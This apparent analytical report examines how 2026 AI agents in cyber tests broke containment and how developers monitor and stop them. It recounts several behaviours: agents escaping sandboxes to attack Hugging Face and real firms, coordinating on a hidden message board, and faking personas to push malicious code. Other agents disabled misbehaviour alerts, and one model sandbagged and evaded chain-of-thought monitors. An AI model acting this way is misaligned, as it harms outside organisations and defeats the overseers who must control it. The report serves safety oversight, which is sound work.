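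A delay also gives defenders time to install fixes for flaws that existing models have found. Developers can improve their isolation and monitoring before a more skilled agent tests them. But attackers will use the same months to exploit unpatched systems with the models they have. Whether an extra year would help defenders or attackers therefore probably depends on whether defenders spend it making repairs.

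Waiting for oversight is partly compatible with giving defenders capable agents now, because slowing work on the next model doesn't take the current one away from them. OpenAI's pauses applied to its own training and testing, and it can widen defenders' access to Astra while holding back Astra's successor. Delay seriously disadvantages defenders when attackers already have something that current models can't counter.

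### Whether rivals would slow down too

The US government has declined to impose a slower pace. According to InfoCom, President Trump has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress and has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. He has also played down wider concerns about AI.

Companies have made the same argument about each other. In February, Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause in dangerous circumstances, reasoning that the world becomes less safe if one company stops while its rivals continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. OpenAI paused in September without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), and Altman and Brockman say the pause hurt its competitive position.

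Anthropic's later decision to delay unilaterally shows that rivalry leaves some room for caution. Amodei estimates that leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, assuming Chinese developers didn't slow down. A company could accept such a delay occasionally, but not after every model. The lead over other US companies is only a few months, and Google showed little sign of slowing its releases. It put out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports.

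Amodei therefore combines his speed limit with tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, which he thinks would preserve the American lead and give developers room to be careful. Trump is also concerned about China but draws the opposite conclusion. If export controls can preserve the lead, the US can use some of it to work on safety. Trump's objection is much stronger if they can't, but even then an American company might be unable to control the agents it builds faster.

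Common rules would reduce the burden on any one company. Amodei welcomed the White House accord that companies signed in September, but argues that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

### Whether speed rules out approving single actions

Much cyber security work is slow enough that a person could approve many of a defender's actions. Astra's first browser exploit and GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardened network, for example, typically took many hours. However, some steps within an attack are much faster. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. The two periods add up to an hour, which is short compared with the whole of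 AISI's test but long enough for an agent to copy a database.

The number of decisions may be a bigger obstacle than their speed. If a company's defensive agents propose 5,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to consider each, the company needs about 21 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without a break. Under that pressure, the reviewers would probably start approving requests by reflex.

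An autonomy envelope reduces this work without abandoning human approval. A company can let an agent block a suspicious connection for ten minutes, because staff can easily undo a mistake, while still requiring a person to approve deleting data or disconnecting a hospital. This is compatible with the security agencies' advice that people approve high-impact actions, as long as the operator decides in advance which actions those are. To respond at machine speed, the operator therefore has to give up individual approval only for actions that can't wait, and most of those should be easy to reverse.

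That compromise works only if the agent cannot change its own envelope. A simple defensive tool that isolates network segments could hardly do so, but an agent trained to break into systems might, which is why Zhuo and colleagues want to keep such agents off live networks.

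## Do permissions and isolation hold against an agent skilled at breaking into systems?

Isolation is needed to keep such agents off live networks, but it repeatedly failed in 2026. Agents in tests and training runs reached systems belonging to outside companies and strangers, although nobody had asked them to. At OpenAI in July, agents got through barriers that the company had built and tested. In most of the other cases, the people in charge wrongly believed there was a barrier or hadn't thought they needed one, so those cases don't count against enforced limits in the same way.

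The first row of the table is based on a complaint California filed against OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on it.

| Case | Task and permitted access | What the agents reached | Who noticed, and how long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, Australian government websites, June | Unclear | Non-public data, California alleges | Unclear |
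| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face, July | Cyber test in a sandbox, with an internal service for installing software but no internet | The internet, dozens of Hugging Face servers and an OpenAI research cluster | Hugging Face cut them off after two days; OpenAI's alert came six days later |
| Anthropic agents, three organisations, from April | Hacking exercises against fictional targets, supposedly without internet | Real systems at all three organisations | Anthropic, at least 12 weeks after the earliest case |
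| OpenAI agent in a test by Irregular | The same kind of exercise | A real website and its data | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July; delay unclear |
| Anthropic and OpenAI agents at AISI, 25–28 July | Hacking exercise on simulated networks, with internet access for downloading tools | Real people and organisations, in 19 unsanctioned actions | AISI, up to three days after the first action |
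| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Training with restricted internet access | A public chatbot | OpenAI; delay unclear |

Shajari's two sets help sort these cases. An agent *breaks a boundary* when it gets past a barrier that had kept some action out of K, the set of things the agent can do. An agent has *over-wide access* when the action was in K from the start, although the people running the agent never meant to authorise it. If the retailer's tester picks the lock on the payroll office, she has broken a boundary. If somebody left the office open and told her that everything in the building was part of the exercise, her access was over-wide.

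Breaking a boundary takes skill. Over-wide access takes almost none, so even a fairly weak agent can do damage with it.

### How agents got out of OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to exploit flawed software and bring back a piece of secret text as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its sandbox. By 8 July, some had reached the public internet through previously unknown flaws. On 11 July, they entered Hugging Face's production systems to look for material that would help them pass the test. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. By 19 July, agents also had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

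*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days the three spent at OpenAI studying what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Greenblatt writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board. California alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

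Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it. Dubach writes on his own website that the agents' access ended on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, and the company made the connection the next day, when the two companies compared the stolen credentials.

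OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Its technical report on the incident lists several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to this same test, but the responders on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the service they used for installing software, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found.

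OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July after repairing the known holes, but agents found others and were back on the internet the next day.

Part of the problem was that the agents had too much access. OpenAI acknowledges that it had given them a shared credential for the software service, which they used to build the first message board without exploiting any flaw. Under a stricter reading of least privilege, each run would have had its own credential and no way to write anything that another run could read.

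The message board weakened the other defences by letting agents share ways through them. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through a barrier. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. If OpenAI adds a second barrier of equal strength and each agent has to beat both alone, the chance that at least one gets through both is about 0.1%. But if the agent that beats the first barrier can tell the others how, all 1,200 can start work on the second, and the chance that the group gets through both is about 49%.

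OpenAI now recommends several independent controls, reasoning that a group of agents would have to defeat all of them at once. This reasoning holds only if the agents can't share what they learn, so isolating agents from each other may matter as much as keeping them off the internet.

Some isolation held. The agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for further attacks. Modal confirmed that the isolation protecting the rest of its platform was intact, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. This is mildly encouraging, though the agents were looking for test answers and may have had little reason to attack those systems.

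### The tests that were accidentally online

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, a model broke into real systems, at a total of three organisations.

The models' task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look.

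In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on.

Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into its systems. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that it was still in a simulation.

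An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting its review, but the earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed anything. These break-ins might have stayed unknown if OpenAI hadn't published its own incidents.

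OpenAI (2026) reports that, in a similar case during Irregular's tests, one of its models exploited a real website that shared a fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has separately said its AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have, but gives no details of the task or the permitted access.

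### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that used seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. The instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

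| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 acted outside its scope in about one run in five, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. One agent took most of these actions in a sustained effort. The runs also influenced each other, since that agent's successors found and used accounts and instructions left for them, and Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

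In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

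The agents did all of this without trying to break out of the sandbox, which kept them away from AISI's other internal systems. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, which let them download tools but also let them write to strangers. It had authorised attacks only on the simulated networks, but had not told the agents what they could use the internet for, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

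The test itself probably made agents more likely to go beyond their scope, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task otherwise. But agents also went beyond their scope in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and the institute stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

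### Which remedy fits which failure

The agents in the AISI and Irregular incidents had too much access, while the Hugging Face incident mainly involved a broken boundary. The OpenAI training run of 20 September falls somewhere between these two categories, because OpenAI had restricted the agent's internet access but left a gap. Classifying the Australian websites incident would require knowing what OpenAI had allowed the models to reach.

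Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been given false information about their surroundings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* instead finds that, as in OpenAI's case, a model kept pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

I think both are right, about different things. Anthropic is describing how Claude got access to real systems, and the institute is describing what Claude did once it had it. Closing the connection would have protected all three organisations. It would not have changed Opus 4.7's readiness to continue an attack on a company it had recognised as real. (The newest of the three models did stop, but Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.)

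The remedy for overly broad access is to compare the agent's actual access with its intended authority before the run starts. This is routine and takes fairly little effort. Somebody tries every route to the internet and closes those the task doesn't need. AISI now requires a positive reason for granting internet access, and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring that can block an action. Clear instructions also help. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope.

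That check would not have been enough at OpenAI in July, because the main boundary was where the company intended it to be. Developers facing this problem need barriers that don't share a weakness and fewer services connecting the sandbox to anything else. They also need to attack their own barriers repeatedly, since the next model may find a hole that the last one missed. OpenAI is adding two separate layers of network isolation, controls that stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits, and regular attacks on these barriers by its own models.

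In both kinds of case, agents often went out of scope because they were stuck. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Two of Anthropic's three incidents began when Claude couldn't reach its simulated target. Developers can reduce this pressure by removing impossible tasks and rewarding agents for reporting that they cannot finish, which OpenAI says it is now doing.

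Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This is persuasive for cases where an agent breaks through a boundary, but too pessimistic for cases where it was given too much access. A working block on internet access would have stopped the attacks from Irregular's environment, in which the Claude models used only basic techniques.

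### Would OpenAI's safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but its technical report claims only that they would have detected it. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions that come with Codex could reduce the model's tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure by more than 99%. Codex's reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says that its newer monitoring would have raised an alert before the break-in.

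Detection might not have led anyone to stop the agents. In June, OpenAI's staff received an alert, correctly linked it to the test and let the test continue. Even if the number of agents willing to attack fell a hundredfold, from 700 to seven, one of the seven could still find a way out and post it for the others, though the others would also be less inclined to use it.

Developers also can't leave every safeguard on in a test meant to measure a model's full ability. They can still monitor the model, because monitoring can run without making it refuse anything. OpenAI now requires monitoring in all training and testing where models at least as capable as Sol use tools.

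OpenAI has decided to train frontier models without live internet access, which addresses the most obvious form of excessive access. Under its August rules, high-risk work may use only a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Other research may fetch live pages through that service, but only case by case. An agent can then practise reading the web without being able to message anyone on it.

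But the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't supposed to have live internet access either. OpenAI concedes that withholding a direct connection wasn't enough, because the agents could reach other services that had one. Offline training therefore depends on isolating the training environment and the services it connects to, including the one that supplies the stored pages.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have verified the claim about safeguards or the move offline. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June. The investigators published in August, before OpenAI's November statement about offline training. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged, helped validate key findings about the incident, but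 OpenAI names no outsider who repeated its safeguard experiments.

Anthropic similarly claims that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. When it published its account, it was discussing an independent review with METR. AISI also planned to have METR review its own incident.

### California's count of 80

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

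The figure of 80 counts cases the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK. A loss of control might mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to the break-in at Hugging Face. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", which makes the other 79 sound more like it than the public evidence supports.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it points to its published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. Other developers have also had incidents, so OpenAI is not unusual in that respect, but this doesn't show that its safeguards were adequate.

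California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. A court could count violations in quite different ways, but if it counted 80 against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court-ordered changes would probably matter far more.

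### How many runs passed without incident

Calculating a rate from the 80 losses of control requires knowing how many runs OpenAI carried out. Eighty in 8,000 runs would be one in 100, while 80 in 80 million would be one in a million.

AISI found unsanctioned actions of any kind in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12, and gave every agent an open internet connection. Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, which it found in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and the connection may have been closed in many of those runs. Because of these differences, the nearly 2,000-fold gap between the rates doesn't show how much more dangerous AISI's setup was. A fairer comparison would need the number of Anthropic's runs in which the internet was available.

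To measure how well barriers hold against an agent that tries to get past them, developers would still have to count both the attempts their barriers stopped and those that succeeded. They would also need to know how many incidents they had missed. That number could be large, given that some organisations never noticed Claude in their systems.

METR has asked for outside investigators to get complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to rerun the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also wants them to be able to search training data for similar incidents, which would show how often these had happened before anyone was looking for them.

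## How much of an agent's work can people monitor?

Anthropic had a record of its agents' first break-in for at least 12 weeks before anyone at the company noticed the break-in. Recording what an agent does is much easier than getting someone to look at the right part of the record in time.

### A person for every step

Suppose a company's agents request 10,000 approvals a day and a person spends one minute on each. The reviews would take about 167 hours, which is a day's work for about 21 people working eight hours without a break. The earlier example of 5,000 requests at two minutes each needed the same number of reviewers, so halving the review time doesn't reduce the staff needed if the number of requests doubles. At a million requests a day, the company would need more than 2,000 reviewers.

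One minute is also not much time to find out who owns the system an agent wants to connect to. Reviewers also get used to approving requests, because so few are bad. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who handles 480 a day sees a bad one about every two days. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time, so a company that measured only accuracy would rate that person highly. The company could plant bad requests to see who catches them, though this adds to the workload.

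MeriTalk (2026) reports that US officials at a conference in Washington on 21 October disagreed about how much of an agent's work people can monitor. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, because of cutbacks and limited contract support. He would rather have agents do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

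The two may be closer than they sound, because a person can be "in the loop" by setting the goal and approving only the dangerous actions. But Rojas's version depends on honest reports. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports, so somebody still has to compare the reports with what the agent did.

People who approve actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it was persistent. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then restored some of it after adding monitoring of the whole course of a task.

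Software can review far more material than people can, but often does it less well. The three METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their warning that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt, one of the researchers, found that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said that good ways to oversee many agents working together are lacking.

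### From alert to stop

OpenAI has published several figures for how quickly it can notice and stop a misbehaving agent. All of them are the company's own.

| What OpenAI timed | Time |
|---|---|
| Replay of the Hugging Face incident: from the agents' escape to an alert | About 30 minutes |
| September incident: from the breach to an alert | Within 15 minutes |
| September incident: from the alert to a person reviewing it | 3 minutes |
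| September incident: from that review to a manual shutdown | About 2.5 hours |
| New stopping system: from an order to stop until the model can do no more | At most 35 seconds |

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring. Business Today reports that in the replay, the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to intervene. But OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what it needed to catch, and there is no published independent validation of the result.

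The September incident, in which an agent in training reached a public chatbot, is better evidence because it was new to the monitors. The alert came quickly and a person looked at it almost at once, but the run continued for hours. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

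OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to the model without relying on the job to stop itself. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when a person or software orders a stop. Control Room would therefore have shortened the September shutdown but not the confusion before it. OpenAI has not disclosed any independent tests of the system, how often it has stopped a job, or how many of those stops were due to false alarms.

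To deal with indecision, OpenAI is working on a safeguard that pauses activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Its most urgent alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes, so a pause might take about 45 minutes in total. During Anthropic's incidents, 15 real systems ran one model's malicious software in about an hour. A 45-minute response would have prevented some of that harm, but probably not all of it. Pausing an agent also doesn't reverse what it has already done. For example, if it has copied a password, staff still have to change it.

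### Work that nobody is watching

Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on frontier training runs and on models its employees were using, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that this internal research model was the main driver of the intrusion.

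A developer that monitors only its riskiest work has to judge the risk beforehand, and it is likely to do this least accurately for a new model. OpenAI has largely stopped relying on that judgement for its strongest models. By 29 October, it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as Astra. It was also monitoring all of its employees' use of Codex.

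A company can still fail to monitor some of the work it means to monitor. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found several gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July. About 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems and is still working on one, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes.

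Missing 10% of the traffic matters more than it may seem. In the first worked example, an agent took 10 out-of-scope actions a day and monitors caught 99% of them, so they missed one every ten days. If those monitors see only 90% of the agent's work, they catch about 89% of its out-of-scope actions and miss slightly more than one a day. The number of misses rises elevenfold although the monitors are as accurate as before. (This assumes that the agent misbehaves equally often in the work they see and the work they don't.)

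Customers' agents get less human attention than OpenAI's own. When customers use OpenAI's most cyber-capable models with tools, its monitoring can pause a conversation and alert business customers, but it does not routinely refer cases to OpenAI's staff. The monitoring can also have less context because OpenAI has promised not to retain some customers' data. Customers have good reasons to want that privacy, but it means they may be the only people able to notice a problem.

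Agents can also reduce monitoring coverage themselves. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened and turned off alerts in a system meant to flag misbehaviour while working on two internal coding tasks. The company had no satisfying explanation and was assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid being monitored. The agents might instead have treated the alerts as ordinary code to tidy up. Either way, agents should not be able to change the systems that monitor them without a person's approval, just as the security agencies advise for logs.

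### What written reasoning can show

An agent's purpose is often unclear from a record of its actions. When the retailer's test agent opens a configuration file, it may be looking for weaknesses, as it should, or for a way into the bank. If its chain of thought includes a plan to try the bank's credential, a monitor can raise an alarm before the agent connects to the bank. Similarly, OpenAI describes a model that writes down its intention to cheat as more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

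But a model can do part of its work without writing it down in its chain of thought, and what it does write may be misleading. Pachocki said in August that a model's reasoning is not always an accurate picture of its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A human tester's notebook has the same weakness, since she may not write down everything she intends or know exactly why she opened one file before another.

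Training can make monitoring harder. If a developer penalises a model whenever its chain of thought reveals bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them and carry on misbehaving. OpenAI has observed this in its own research, so it tries not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, although it has sometimes done so by accident. When a training example sets off its monitors, the company does not change the model's reward or remove the example. This is meant to keep the reasoning informative, but it also means giving up an obvious way to correct the model.

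Researchers also rely on readable reasoning to judge whether training works. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes experiments with Apollo Research on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The researchers taught two older models to reason about rules against covert actions before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other, but rare, serious failures remained. OpenAI warned that the results depended on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning, and that the models' ability to recognise tests might have distorted the results.

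### Better behaved but harder to read

With Astra, this problem appeared in a released product. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately perform badly without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions.

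OpenAI says most of the evidence comes from tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, so the results show what Astra can do more than what it is inclined to do. In other tests, Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also saw no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

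Given these caveats, deliberate evasion in ordinary use is less likely. But a model that behaves better and reveals less is still hard to judge, because both changes lead monitors to flag fewer actions. In the invented figures below, monitors flagged an older model 90 times in a million actions and its successor 30 times.

| | Bad actions per million | Share caught | Flags | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
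| Older model | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Successor, if monitors catch as much as before | 33 | 90% | 30 | 3 |
| Successor, if they catch half | 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| Successor, if they catch a tenth | 300 | 10% | 30 | 270 |

The developer sees the same 30 flags in each of the last three rows. In the middle one, the successor behaves better than the older model, but three times as many of its bad actions go unnoticed. In the last row, its behaviour is three times worse.

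Other evidence can rule out some of these possibilities. For example, OpenAI's honeypot test counted attacks on a target, which leave traces whatever the model writes. A fall in attacks is more convincing than a fall in suspicious reasoning. But such tests cover only situations that somebody has thought to build. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

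### The cases that monitors miss

A developer needs to know what share of bad actions its monitors catch to choose between the rows of that table. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that it could not confidently quantify the bad actions its monitor failed to flag in real traffic.

Estimating how often monitors miss out-of-scope actions is hard when misses are rare. Suppose one action in 100,000 is out of scope and monitors miss 5% of those. That leaves one missed action in every two million, which people could find only by reading actions that nobody has flagged. One reviewer reading 480 actions a day would need about 17 working years on average to come across a single case, and the 21 reviewers from the earlier example would need more than nine months. They would also have to recognise it, and one case would be far too few to give a reliable rate.

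Developers test their monitors on cases where they already know the answer. OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. These tests can show that a monitor is bad and help a company choose between two monitors. They are less reliable for estimating what share of problems a monitor catches in real use, because the most worrying misses may be unlike anything in the test set. OpenAI's October account of its monitoring did not give detection rates even for these tests.

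### What monitoring costs

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the amount varies considerably between kinds of work. The estimate applies only to monitored computing, so if OpenAI monitored half of its computing, monitoring would add 10% to the total. The Next Web reports that the company has not disclosed the share it monitors, and that a spokesperson said customers would not pay for this internal monitoring. In September, OpenAI extended monitoring to all customer use of Astra with tools, again at what it called significant cost.

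Adding 20 per cent to the cost of a run is a lot for a company that spends billions on computing, but it is cheap compared with human review. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened network cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours. Monitoring at the same rate would add about $34, not enough to pay a security expert to watch for even one of those hours. Developers can also pay for better monitoring. In OpenAI's tests, monitors based on Sol caught significantly more than monitors based on two of its sister models, partly because OpenAI had tuned the instructions to Sol.

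An automated monitor can still produce more alerts than people can check carefully. If agents take a million actions a day, 10 of them out of scope, a monitor that wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless actions will produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. Roughly 99 of every 100 alerts will be false. If staff need ten minutes to check each alert, the company will need 21 full-time reviewers, who are also likely to start dismissing alerts as readily as other reviewers approve requests. At OpenAI, false alarms prevent the company from keeping round-the-clock alerts on all its work, so only frontier training can trigger an alert to staff at any hour.

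A developer can reduce false alarms by making its monitors less sensitive, but the monitors will then miss more real cases. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the share of real cases the monitors miss, which is the figure developers find hardest to measure.

### Who watches the developer

Outsiders cannot verify most of these figures, which is one reason to put independent assessors inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the organisations will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These can include unreleased models, source code, training data and records from the monitoring systems.

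| Assessor | What it will assess | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases that tests and monitors missed | Not stated | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
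| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Not stated | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's work is the most relevant to missed cases, because METR can choose its own searches and experiments within the selected run and so may find failures that OpenAI wasn't looking for. METR may also assess the monitors themselves, but it and OpenAI must first agree on the scope. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. thezvi reports that OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like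 contract work than independent assessment.

Critics complain that this is far less than the employee-like access Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

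Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called the pledge "an awkward overpromise". The three are in dispute with OpenAI, but they know better than most outsiders what an employee can see. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

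OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list. They can also ask OpenAI to confirm in a formal statement what employees have told them, and if it refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This improves on the summer's pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from their public summary. AI companies also worry that evaluators could pass trade secrets to rivals, which is a fair reason for some limits.

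The limits matter more for some questions than for others. METR doesn't need Slack to search a training run for misbehaviour. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor who wanted to know how often staff let a run continue after an alert, as they did in June, would need to read their messages from the time.

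## What existing frameworks say about the limits of monitoring

An assessor checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices would also need a written standard to judge against. Most leading developers have published one, usually called a frontier safety framework, and governments have added laws, codes and guidance. Almost all of these documents rely on monitoring somewhere, but few cover what a developer must do if its monitoring gets worse.

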